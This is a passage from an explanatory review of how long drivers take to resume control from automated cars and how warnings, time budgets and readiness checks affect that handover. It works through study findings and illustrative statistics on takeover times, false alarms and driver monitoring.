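Most takeover times are around two or three seconds, but some are much longer. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has roughly this shape. An illustrative example has a mean of 2.72 seconds and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report a spread of 1.45 seconds, but that is the spread of the 520 averages, not of individual drivers' times.

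The logarithm then has a variance of ln(1 + (1.5/2.72)²), or 0.266, and so a standard deviation of 0.515. Its mean is ln 2.72 − 0.266/2, or 0.868. From these two numbers we can work out how slow the slowest drivers are:

- 95th percentile: exp(0.868 + 1.645 × 0.515) ≈ 5.6 seconds
- 99th percentile: exp(0.868 + 2.326 × 0.515) ≈ 7.9 seconds

If the time allowed equalled the mean, about 40% of drivers would not have touched the controls by the time it ran out. That share would fall to about 2% with seven seconds and about 0.3% with the ten seconds that Drive Pilot allowed.

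These figures leave the driver no time to act. A driver who needs three seconds to change lanes must start within the first four seconds of a seven-second budget, and about 16% would start later. The budget would have to be 12.9 seconds to leave 99% of drivers five seconds to act. A car at 120 km/h covers 430 metres in that time.

Two groups of drivers can also have the same average but very different numbers of slow drivers, so a carmaker can't tell from the mean alone how many will run out of time. If the standard deviation were three seconds instead of 1.5 and the mean stayed the same, 6.6% of drivers would take longer than the seven seconds allowed, more than three times as many as before.

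In the 129 studies, the mean and the standard deviation rose together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more, so an average gives some information about slow drivers. Zhang and colleagues still decline to recommend a safe time budget based on their data. They point out that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers doesn't cover those cases.

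### Five seconds against seven

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' notice, a choice strongly influenced by a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. In that study, 32 BMW employees searched for targets on a screen while a simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. After about 15 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash, and the takeover request sounded. Half the drivers had five seconds before impact and half had seven. Another 17 people drove the same route manually and received no warning.

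On average, drivers given five seconds' notice braked after 2.06 seconds and steered after 2.27. Those given seven seconds braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. Because drivers responded later when they had more notice, the two extra seconds gave them only about one more second to act if they braked and about 0.6 if they steered.

The slower drivers used some of that time to check their mirrors and look over their shoulders, which they did more often than the five-second group. They also braked less. Three drivers in the five-second group were so overtaxed that they came to a full stop unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

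Even with seven seconds' notice, drivers taking over from automation did not drive normally. Their peak acceleration, which shows how close the tyres come to losing grip, averaged 5.67 m/s². Manual drivers with a seven-second view of the crash averaged 1.78 m/s², and even those with a five-second view averaged 2.89 m/s². Most people in both automated groups changed lanes without looking over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

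After exclusions, only 15 drivers remained in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group, most of them young. The difference in peak acceleration between the groups was not statistically significant. The experiment is better evidence that five seconds is too short than that seven is long enough, although later researchers took the seven-second figure from it.

### Drivers in no hurry

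Most handovers will not be emergencies. A car that is about to leave the motorway can warn its driver well in advance, and navigation services already have the locations of many roadworks. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured how long drivers take to resume control when they are under no time pressure.

In one simulator study, 26 participants traveled at 70 mph. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control or hand it back to the car. The researchers told them to comply only when they felt safe doing so. The participants watched the road on one automated drive and read an issue of *National Geographic* on another.

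*Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* gives the full results of the same experiment. The median takeover took 4.57 seconds when drivers were watching the road and 6.06 seconds when they were reading. The median in the earlier papers under review was 2.47 seconds. Individual takeovers ranged from just under 2 seconds to 25.75 seconds, and the slowest was by a driver with nothing to read. Drivers handed control to the car somewhat faster, with medians of 4.2 and 4.4 seconds, though the slowest took nearly 24 seconds.

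The experiment shows how much time people take when they are free to choose. It is weak evidence of what the drivers were capable of, because requests arrived about every half-minute, which gave them plenty of practice, and nothing bad would happen if they waited for a convenient moment.

In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warned against giving drivers seven seconds' notice in routine handovers, a figure taken from studies of emergencies. Drivers under that pressure might swerve, brake harshly or change lanes suddenly, which is acceptable to avoid a crash but endangers everyone nearby in ordinary driving. Stanton added that designers should accommodate the full range of response times, not only the mean or median.

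### Short notice makes drivers look fast

The earlier papers that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed show a pattern that can mislead designers. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* lists the mean takeover times for the four most common time budgets. The last column here is the difference between the time budget and the mean takeover time.

| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Left for acting |
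|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Every budget in the table looks sufficient because drivers hurry when they have less time. A designer who tests a seven-second budget and sees three-second takeovers might decide that four seconds would be enough. A test at four seconds would then produce two-second takeovers and seem to confirm the decision, although the drivers would be no more capable than before.

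To explain this, Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on manual driving between drivers' ability to intervene quickly and their motivation to do so. Drivers grab the wheel immediately when time is short, but check their mirrors and adjust their seat first when they have time to spare. A short takeover time can therefore come from an alert driver or a frightened one, and readers can't tell which from the time alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average is not necessarily something to aim for.

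Quick takeovers tend to be worse. In the meta-regression of 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. This doesn't prove that taking over quickly causes bad driving, because the situations that demand a fast response are also the dangerous ones. Gold and colleagues' experiment is more persuasive because both of its automated groups faced the same crash scenario and only the notice differed.

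Researchers have measured how quickly drivers take over much more often than how well they drive afterward. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 simulator studies. All of them reported takeover times, but only eight reported how often drivers crashed. Four of those eight recorded no crashes. In the others, the crash rate went as high as 60%, depending on how much time drivers had to take over, what was distracting them and where they were looking. In one of the studies, by Wan and Wu, the probability of a crash levelled off near zero once drivers had more than ten seconds.

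Measures of how well a driver takes over can also be misleading. Many researchers record the minimum time to collision, which is how close the car came to hitting something, in seconds. A driver who slams on the brakes may score well on this measure but alarm the passengers and the driver behind. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend combining measures of the car's movement with drivers' own reports.

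### A rule for setting the budget

If takeover time varies this much between people and situations, any fixed amount of notice will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. They ran a simulator experiment to find out how long the buffer should be.

The 57 participants, aged 18 to 72, rode in a simulated car at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway. Each went through nine scenarios that combined three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task. In the task, a blue box moved around a screen, and participants pressed a button whenever it returned to the position it had occupied a set number of steps earlier. Between 30 and 60 seconds into each automated drive, three beeps and a message prompted them to take over. At that point, the car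 was always seven seconds away from a crash site in its lane.

No driver crashed, but heavier traffic made every measure worse. Drivers braked and steered harder, came closer to a collision, felt less safe and less satisfied, and were more likely to want extra time. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision and made them feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered.

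The researchers then compared takeovers by buffer length. Drivers performed best with five to six seconds left after their first deliberate input, with almost no difference between five and six. In this range, satisfaction peaked and perceived risk fell close to zero. Drivers who spent less than a second on the evasive manoeuvre tended to rush or overreact, so the researchers recommend a safety buffer of more than one second.

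This result is hard to interpret because every driver had the same seven seconds, so only those who took over quickly had a long buffer. The drivers with six seconds left had responded in about one. They may have driven better because they had more time, or because they were more alert or skilled to begin with, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also could not show whether an eight-second buffer would have been better still, because drivers had only seven seconds in total.

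The drivers' own preferences help a little here. After each takeover they marked on a scale how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more than seven seconds. Those who had taken over in less than about three seconds would have preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, and the slower ones 5.30. The proposed rule uses these two figures:

- if the predicted takeover time is three seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds
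- if it is longer, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds.

A driver who will probably need two seconds would thus get 8.35 seconds of notice, and one who will probably need five would get 10.30. Oddly, a driver predicted to need 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40 seconds of notice, almost a second less than the 9.35 given to a driver predicted to need 3.0. A carmaker would presumably smooth out this drop.

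The rule's average error in matching the budgets drivers said they wanted was 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven seconds. This is a weak test, because the rule was built from preferences in the same experiment and no participant ever drove with it. The rule also depends on predicting the takeover time before the request goes out. Any underestimate shortens the buffer by the same amount, so if the predicted time is two seconds and the driver takes five, a buffer of 6.35 seconds shrinks to 3.35.

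### When notice comes too early

In their review, Liang and colleagues describe the relationship between notice, or time budget, and outcome as an inverted U. Outcomes are poor when the budget is very short, because drivers panic or run out of time. They improve as the budget grows past the time a driver needs to take over, then peak and slowly decline. A driver who looks up after an early request and sees an empty road may take it for a false alarm and go back to watching a film.

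The curve is a hypothesis that the review sketches without numbers, along with a plan for experiments to measure it. Some evidence supports the downward slope. In one study of two-stage warnings, drivers preferred seven seconds between the stages, and with nine they paid more attention to what they had been doing before. But other studies place the peak much later, if there is one. One experiment in the review tested budgets from 3 to 15 seconds and led to a recommendation of 15. In another, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

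The team's two papers also have conflicting findings about slow drivers. The review compares budgets across published experiments and infers that people who take longer to respond also need a longer buffer. In the 2025 experiment, slow drivers wanted a slightly shorter one. Every driver in that experiment had to make the same single lane change, so it may have missed harder manoeuvres for which slow drivers would want extra time.

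When only the car's sensors can detect an obstacle, the driver rarely gets too much notice, because the sensors' range and the car's speed limit the time available. A car covers the 194 metres in the earlier example in seven seconds at 100 km/h and 11.7 seconds at 60 km/h. Soares and colleagues note that carmakers have tried to secure a reasonable safety margin by restricting Level 3 systems to low speeds, as in traffic jams.

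A car can also give the driver more time by slowing down as soon as it asks them to take over, though the vehicles behind have to slow down too. If it brakes gently at 1.5 m/s² from 100 km/h, it takes 9.4 seconds to cover the same 194 metres, which gives the driver 2.4 more seconds without better sensors. If the driver never responds, the car reaches the end of that distance at about 50 km/h.

When a limit is marked on the car's map, the car can announce it early, as Drive Pilot does with its countdown, then later ask the driver to take over. This avoids much of the conflict between giving too little notice and giving too much.

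### The minute after the takeover

Drivers are at a disadvantage for longer than either the takeover time or the buffer. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and Lai (2014) studied how people drove a simulator after its automation switched off, either at regular intervals or when they had been looking away from the road for some time. In both conditions, drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to hold a stable position in their lane.

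After a lag of about ten seconds, drivers who could predict when the automation would switch off steered more steadily than those who could not, and they kept their eyes on the road ahead more consistently. Merat and colleagues consider it impractical to keep drivers alert by switching the automation off every few minutes, and they call for research into better ways of telling drivers that they will have to take over.

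At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in 35 to 40 seconds. A driver can respond within the time budget and avoid the obstacle, but still be wandering in the lane long after the takeover has counted as a success. A planned handover should therefore finish well before any busy junction or narrow lane. The lane-keeping and braking aids that stay on after the takeover matter most while the driver is still unsteady.

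### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Drivers in a simulator are in no physical danger, so they may respond less urgently. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the direction of an effect to carry over to the road more reliably than its size in seconds. For example, holding a phone will slow drivers' responses in a real car too, but perhaps not by 1.33 seconds.

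The Southampton researchers also ran a road test, in which twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on two British motorways, following the same kind of spoken requests as in the simulator. *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* reports that behaviour in the two settings was similar enough to support using simulators for this research. But all twelve had taken extended driver training, a safety driver sat beside them, and they were responsible for watching the road throughout. The test therefore cannot show how an untrained owner would respond after half an hour of reading email.

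Experiments also give people more practice at takeovers than they would get in ordinary driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people were tested under several conditions, and a single earlier takeover made drivers a second faster. Someone who owns a Level 3 car might go for months between unplanned requests. The automated drives in experiments are also often short, lasting under a minute in Liang and colleagues' experiment. Soares and colleagues describe a study by Bourrelly and others in which longer periods of automation led to slower reactions and sharper evasive manoeuvres.

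The averages also omit participants who never touch the controls, because they have no takeover time to include. This makes the mean look better than it should. On the road, such a driver may be asleep or ill, and a few more seconds of notice are unlikely to help. The car needs a way to find out beforehand that nobody is ready to take over.

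## Warnings: what the request should say and how

Giving a driver ten seconds to take over doesn't help if they don't notice the request. The request has to catch the driver's attention, make clear that they must take over, direct them to the hazard and show how long they have left. It can fail at any of these steps. A driver deep in a phone call may not see a lamp, and one who feels the seat vibrate may not know what it means. Another may understand the request but check the left lane while a lorry brakes on the right. A driver who doesn't know that the car can manage for another half minute may brake hard immediately.

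Drive Pilot's request was hard to miss or misread, but it did not mention the roadworks, and only planned transfers came with a countdown.

### Light, sound and vibration

A car can warn the driver through sight, sound or touch (usually a vibrating seat). Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions*, compared these signals in a simulator while drivers talked on the phone, used a smartphone, watched a video or did nothing else. The table gives the mean takeover times for two of these activities, as Liang and colleagues list them, with standard deviations in brackets.

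| Signal | Phone conversation | Watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s (1.10) | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| Vibration | 2.49 s (1.35) | 2.18 s (1.33) |
| Sound | 2.32 s (1.29) | 2.23 s (1.27) |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s (0.91) | 1.88 s (0.80) |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s (0.99) | 2.05 s (0.99) |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s (1.08) | 1.97 s (0.95) |
| All three | 2.22 s (1.07) | 1.95 s (1.07) |

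During a phone conversation, drivers were on average 0.34 seconds faster with all three signals than with just the visual one, but individual drivers typically differed from the average by about 1.1 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen driver who got all three signals would be faster only about 59% of the time than one who got just the visual signal. Two signals worked about as well as three.

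Yoon and colleagues found that some drivers who were talking on the phone or using a smartphone failed to take over at all when the request was only visual. The main reason to add sound or vibration is therefore to reach people who would miss a visual signal. The average saving of a third of a second is a minor benefit.

More recent results also suggest that drivers can miss a request that has no sound. Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, had 30 drivers watch a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove at 50 km/h. Four times, the car requested a takeover seven seconds before a collision, each time with a different combination of dashboard warning, sound and seat vibration. Of 114 usable trials, 13 ended in failure, eight of them after the only combination without sound, the dashboard warning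 with seat vibration. Drivers failed in 29% of the trials with that combination and in 6% of the others. They took 2.82 seconds to start reacting to it, compared with 0.99 seconds when they got all three signals.

Yet the same pair of signals was among the fastest in the earlier experiment. The type of vibration may explain the difference. Wang, Wang and Cui used a massage cushion to imitate the massage seats in some electric cars, so drivers could have mistaken the takeover request for an ordinary massage. Their sound signal was a voice telling the driver to take over immediately, which is hard to misunderstand. Their two signals therefore differed in clarity as well as in the sense they used.

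Vibration can also make drivers overreact. Drivers braked harder when the voice warning came with a vibrating seat than when it came with a dashboard warning, although they took over about as quickly.

Drivers must also be able to tell a takeover request from the car's other signals. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) proposes using vibration alone to tell drivers who are busy with other tasks about road conditions. Takeover requests usually signal through several senses at once, so drivers should be less likely to mistake vibration alone for a request.

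### An early notice before the request

Some designs split the warning into two stages: an early notice to prepare or watch the road, and a later request to take over. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond mere take-over requests*, tested a version in which the take-over request did not always follow the notice. A car's map can show that a zebra crossing is ahead, but its sensors may detect a pedestrian only a few seconds before a collision.

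The researchers recruited 41 people and analysed the driving of 38. The participants played Candy Crush or Angry Birds on a tablet while a simulated car took them through a town at 50 km/h. On one drive, a voice said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, the takeover request followed seven seconds later, when the car was five seconds from hitting them. On another drive, participants got only the five-second request.

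With the early notice, drivers braked 1.86 seconds after the request on average, compared with 2.30 seconds without it. Their hands were on the wheel about 0.4 seconds before the request, instead of 2.6 seconds after it. Lu and colleagues calculate that in hard braking, starting 0.44 seconds earlier takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. Drivers also reported a lower workload, and 31 of the 38 preferred the two-stage system. The notice rarely made them intervene unnecessarily, as they braked on only one of 114 approaches to empty crossings.

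Drivers in the two-stage condition had 12 seconds' warning and the others had five, so this comparison doesn't show that two stages are better than a single request given just as early. But a single request at 12 seconds would have made drivers take over at every crossing, including the empty ones.

On a final drive, the early notice came and pedestrians stepped out, but the request never followed. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had been relying on the request. The others braked after 2.37 seconds, compared with 1.82 at their previous crossing with both signals. Every pedestrian they had met until then had come with a request, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the earlier drives had taught people to respond to the request instead of the pedestrians. An early notice can therefore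 put a driver in position to act without making them feel responsible for acting.

Planned takeovers leave time for more stages of warning. Researchers have recommended up to 60 seconds' notice before a freeway exit, but *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers* warns that this much notice can make drivers misjudge the urgency. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) reports an experiment in which 32 drivers left a freeway after either a single request or a three-step sequence of information, warning and command. With the sequence, they looked at the road sooner, took over faster and were better prepared. They also trusted the car more and found the task less demanding. The benefits were greatest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before responding.

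An early notice can also show the time left. Holländer and Pfleging tested a countdown and a moving bar that signalled a planned takeover while people used a phone or the car's central screen. The request then came as a sound and a windscreen warning. In a simulator study co-written by Janssen (2017), repeated or quickening sounds before the request led drivers to look at the road more and leave their phone task earlier.

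Wang, Wang and Cui describe a study in which warnings given in stages improved drivers' experience but had no significant effect on how well they took over driving. Dividing a warning into stages may do little if the first stage comes too late to use.

### Requests that name the reason

A driver who responds quickly may still not know what is happening. Researchers use the term *situation awareness* for perceiving one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025) reviewed 34 experiments and identified 23 factors that affect it, including features of the car and the task, the traffic situation, the individual driver and what the driver was doing before the request. The review also examines which information suits each kind of takeover event. For example, a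 driver leaving a motorway needs to find a gap in the next lane, while a driver approaching a crossing needs to look at the kerb.

The simplest way to direct attention is to name the trigger. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, by Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026), tested this with 45 drivers aged 22 to 28 in a simulated Level 3 car. The car could not handle curves with a radius below 230 metres or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. All participants read about these limits beforehand. The researchers then divided them into three groups of 15:

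- One group heard only "Take over! Take over!"
- Another also heard the trigger, such as "Thick fog, take over!"
- The last group heard the trigger too, and after they had switched the automation back on, a voice explained why the car had been unable to continue.

The explanation came later so that it wouldn't distract drivers during the takeover. Each participant completed 13 drives that mixed sharp and gentle curves with thick and thin fog, and the car requested a takeover in eight of them. On the fourteenth drive, the request failed. The automation switched off at a sharp curve, and the car would hit the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later if the driver did nothing.

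Seven drivers in the first group crashed, as did six who had heard only the triggers and one who had also heard explanations. Twelve of the 15 drivers who had heard explanations took over before the automation switched off, compared with nine of the 30 others. In a test of their knowledge of the car's limits, the three groups had median scores of 9, 12 and 13 out of 13. The extra information did not significantly increase workload.

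Naming the trigger improved drivers' test scores but did little to prevent crashes, so the later explanation seems to account for most of the reduction in crashes. Matsuo and colleagues suggest that a driver who hears only "fog" doesn't learn how thick it must be before the car needs help. However, the experiment made learning easier than it would be in ordinary driving, because participants had no film or game to distract them and the failed request came after many similar drives on the same day. An owner who seldom gets a request has far fewer chances to learn and is more likely to forget between requests.

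A shorter request can work better than a longer one. In an experiment by Wright and others that Matsuo and colleagues review, drivers were more likely to avoid a crash after hearing "crosswalk ahead" than after the same words followed by an instruction to scan for pedestrians. The short warning also did better than a plain order to take over.

Drivers can also feel better informed without noticing more. Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, tested eight ways of presenting information against presenting none, in an online study of 225 people. Abstract information raised participants' subjective ratings but did not improve their objective situation awareness. This gap is a reason to distrust studies that only ask people how aware they felt, although watching a monitor at home is a poor substitute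 for driving.

### Displays that stay on

A car can continuously show how well it is coping, instead of waiting until it needs help. Designers have tried rows of dashboard lights that show the automation's current ability, and strips of light around the cabin that change colour with uncertainty. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Beller and others in which a symbol appeared whenever the situation was unclear, such as when the car in front was between two lanes. When the automation then failed, drivers who had seen the symbol intervened with more time to spare. But a display that is always on competes for attention with a film or game, and people who want to do something else may ignore it.

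A confidence display also doesn't help if the car's sensors miss a pedestrian, because the car's confidence may stay high and no request will follow. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested displays for these silent failures with 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car. One group's display drew boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, a second group's drew a green line along the car's planned path, and a third group's did both. A fourth group had no display. Each driver faced six hazards the car had missed. Drivers with a display could discover a failure by noticing that a pedestrian had no box or that the green line ran through a pedestrian.

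The boxes improved situation awareness the most, and the planned path increased trust the most. Wang, He and colleagues also found signs that the displays improved takeovers by improving situation awareness. These results are tentative because only 12 people tested each display and drivers reported their own situation awareness. The gain in trust is not clearly a benefit, since the car had just failed to detect a hazard. Drivers can notice a missing box only if they are watching the road, so this kind of display suits Level 2 better than Level 3.

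### The cost of needless requests

Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) found in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* that drivers respond to conflicts more safely when earlier requests give them more time. But the earlier a car sends a request, the less reliably it can predict that it will need help. If most requests are unnecessary, people may learn to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Lu and colleagues cite two driving studies that found this effect, one of frequent low-confidence notices and one of false alarms. Users of software agents that keep asking for approval face a similar problem.

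One experiment suggests that missed hazards can do more harm than false alarms. Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, put 60 people in simulated cars that recognised road events correctly 93%, 80% or 60% of the time. After the car missed an event, drivers took about 0.41 seconds longer over their next takeover. False alarms had a small effect that was not statistically significant. However, people who tolerate false alarms during an experiment may start ignoring them after months of commuting.

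To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a car continuously estimates the probability that it is approaching something it can't handle, and sends a request when the estimate reaches a threshold p. Suppose also that its estimates are accurate, so that trouble follows 20% of the time when it estimates a 20% chance. There will then be (1 − p)/p needless requests for every genuine one. The table assumes 20 genuine problems a year and uses invented amounts of notice.

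| Threshold | Notice | Genuine requests | Needless requests | Drivers who act too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 s | 20 | 5 | 12.7 |
| 50% | 7 s | 20 | 20 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 10 s | 20 | 80 | 0.4 |

The last column uses the illustrative lognormal curve with a mean of 2.72 seconds and assumes drivers need three seconds to act after taking over. The 12.7 figure is probably too high, because real drivers hurry when they have less notice.

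Lowering the threshold from 50% to 20% prevents nearly three late responses a year but adds 60 needless requests. If those needless requests lead drivers to ignore more than about 14% of genuine ones, the lower threshold causes more failures than the higher one, assuming that drivers ignore no requests at the 50% threshold.

Wang and Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in recordings of Level 2 cars on public roads. Its model predicts when drivers will end automated control by comparing how quickly a car is closing on the vehicle ahead with how a human driver would respond. At a strict threshold, it flagged 33.1% of disengagements and raised a false alarm in 2.3% of the periods without one. A looser threshold flagged 57.1% of disengagements, but the false-alarm rate rose more than fourfold, to 10.0%. Most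 of a journey passes without a disengagement, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. The model also predicts what drivers did, which isn't always what they needed to do.

*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes the same choice for automatic emergency braking, where engineers must accept either more misses or more false alarms. A warning system can partly avoid this choice by using two thresholds. The car can prompt the driver to watch the road at 20% and to take over only at 50%. In the example, 100 early notices a year would then lead to 40 takeover requests, half of them genuine. The other 60 notices would each take only a few seconds of the driver's attention.

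In the zebra-crossing experiment, two in five early notices led to a request, and drivers kept looking up when they heard a notice. But each drive lasted about 14 minutes, and Lu and colleagues caution that people might stop complying if they used the system for longer on real roads.

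## Checking readiness and confirming who has control

A clear request sent in good time can still reach a driver who is asleep, ill or lost in thought. The car needs evidence that someone could respond before it sends the request, and evidence afterwards that someone has. Its sensors detect only physical signs, from which it has to infer what the driver has understood.

### What a car can observe

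A seat sensor detects whether anyone is sitting there. Sensors in the steering wheel detect hands touching or pulling on it, and the car records recent steering and pedal inputs. A camera facing the driver tracks head position, gaze direction and the eyelids. The eye aspect ratio, the height of the eye opening divided by its width, falls as the eye closes. *A Subject-Independent Temporal Framework for Behavioural Eye-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* used this ratio and three related signals to detect drowsiness in drivers whose data was excluded from training. A simple statistical method had the highest average accuracy, and neural networks designed to follow changes over time did not consistently beat it.

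A driver can be watching the road without being ready to take control. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) treats readiness as four parts that develop at different rates: watching the road, understanding the traffic, deciding to step in and being able to drive. A camera can measure where a driver is looking, but the car has to infer the rest. *Highly automated driving* mentions a limit of eye tracking, which is that drivers sometimes look straight at a hazard without registering it.

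Knowing that someone is paying attention now also doesn't show how they will react. *Driver-WM* (2026) points out that of two drivers with the same predicted takeover time, one may regain control smoothly while the other hesitates or overcorrects. The car's own braking or lane change also affects how the driver reacts.

Driver monitoring in production cars can miss even visible signs of inattention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and listed the limits of driver monitoring among the safety issues. CNN (2026) reported that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road.

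### How well models predict a takeover

Researchers train models to predict takeovers from these signals, and the models' reported accuracy depends on what they predict. *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises two models from 2021. One of them, DeepTake, was 96% accurate on whether drivers intended to take over, 93% on how long they would take and 83% on how well they would do it. The other separated good takeovers from poor ones about 70% of the time. The quality of a takeover matters most for safety and seems to be the hardest to predict. The paper also cites studies in which such models did worse with new drivers and new situations.

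*Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) shows how large that drop can be. Four men supervised a Level 2 Toyota Prius on public highways while wearing wristbands that recorded heart rate, skin conductance, temperature and movement. Models then sorted 30-second stretches of driving into four levels of driver awareness. They were right 92.68% of the time when trained on a man's own data, but about 54% of the time when trained on data from the other three. A carmaker would have no such data on a new buyer, so its accuracy would start closer to the lower figure.

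The higher figure is also inflated, because much of the test data nearly repeated the training data. Each stretch began three seconds after the one before, so neighbouring stretches shared 27 seconds of data, and the researchers split the stretches between training and testing at random.

Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, also divided their data by trial instead of by driver. They measured people's pupils and eye movements during the five seconds before a request in a simulator, then predicted how quickly each person would press a takeover button. Their best model was 81.8% accurate, which is 18 correct predictions in a test set of about 22 trials. The next-best model made 16. The researchers had discarded 60 of their 168 trials because of incomplete eye tracking and other faults, which removed 15 of the 42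 participants altogether, but a car on the road can't exclude drivers whose eyes its camera fails to track.

It is harder still to detect what drivers intend before they act. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BATON*, collected recordings of everyday driving with Level 2 systems and tested models on 162 hours of them, from 150 drivers. With pedal and steering signals, the best model caught 28% of takeovers with one false alarm per hour. Without those signals, and with data that ended at least a second before the driver acted, the models caught at most 2%. Video of the road and the cabin added almost nothing. Most of these takeovers were the driver's own choice, so the test shows how poorly a car can foresee a decision to take over, but not whether it can tell a ready driver from an unready one.

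Readiness also depends on what the driver will face. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulator study of 38 drivers. After their first input, drivers needed about 15 seconds to get clear of a pedestrian who had stepped into the road, and about 8.6 seconds to get clear of a crashed car. Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand made no significant difference to these times. Skin conductance, which often rises with mental load, showed fewer peaks during the tasks than without them. A monitor that took fewer peaks to mean a lower mental load would have misjudged these drivers. It would also have needed to account for the hazard ahead, which affected their times more than the tasks did.

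### What passing a check proves

Suppose a car checks 1,000 drivers before handing over, and 900 of them are ready. The check passes 95% of ready drivers and 20% of unready ones. These rates are invented, but the method works for any others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a driver who passes is unready is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%.

A second check with the same error rates, independent of the first, would reduce this to 0.5%.

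| | Ready drivers who pass | Unready drivers who pass | Unready share of those who pass | Ready drivers turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 900 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| One check | 855 | 20 | 2.3% | 45 (5%) |
| Two independent checks | 812 | 4 | 0.5% | 88 (9.75%) |

The second check stops 16 more unready drivers but also turns away about 43 more ready ones. If U is the loss from handing control to an unready driver and F is the loss from the fallback used when a driver is refused, such as stopping in the lane, the second check prevents a loss of 16 × (U − F) but adds a loss of 43 × F. It therefore helps only if U is more than about 3.7 times F. Where stopping is nearly as dangerous as handing control to a drowsy driver, a single check is better.

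The result also depends on how many people are ready before the check. If only 60% of drivers were ready after an hour of films, 12.3% of the transfers approved by the same single check would go to an unready person. A carmaker that measures the error rate among alert volunteers will underestimate it for tired customers.

Real checks are seldom independent, because the same circumstances can make several of them fail together. A daydreaming driver may have both hands on the wheel, open eyes and a steady gaze, and so pass every test the car has. Repeating a check a second later gives almost the same result. Suppose the second check passed 80% of the unready drivers who passed the first, instead of 20%. Sixteen unready drivers would remain, and the unready share would fall only from 2.3% to 1.9%, while the car would still turn away 88 ready drivers. A second check helps more if it fails for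 different reasons. For example, a camera could watch the driver's eyes while the car also asks the driver to respond to something on the road.

The invented rates may be higher than real checks can achieve. The best model in *Highly automated driving* used tests of drivers' attention and mental control, taken outside the simulator, to predict who would take over successfully. It correctly classified 79.4% of the successes and 60.4% of the failures. Applied to the same 1,000 drivers, a check with those rates would reject about 185 ready drivers, and 5.3% of the transfers it approved would still go to unready drivers.

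When a driver's readiness is in doubt, a car can also give more notice instead of refusing to hand over control. Mostafavi and colleagues propose that the car look up similar past takeovers, reuse the time budget from the one that went best, and correct that budget afterwards. Suppose an earlier driver was given eight seconds and took over in three. If a new driver is given the same eight seconds but takes five and drives poorly, the car stores ten seconds for the next similar case. The researchers are still testing the idea, and it works only if the car can predict its own limits early enough to offer the extra time.

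### Pedals, button or wheel

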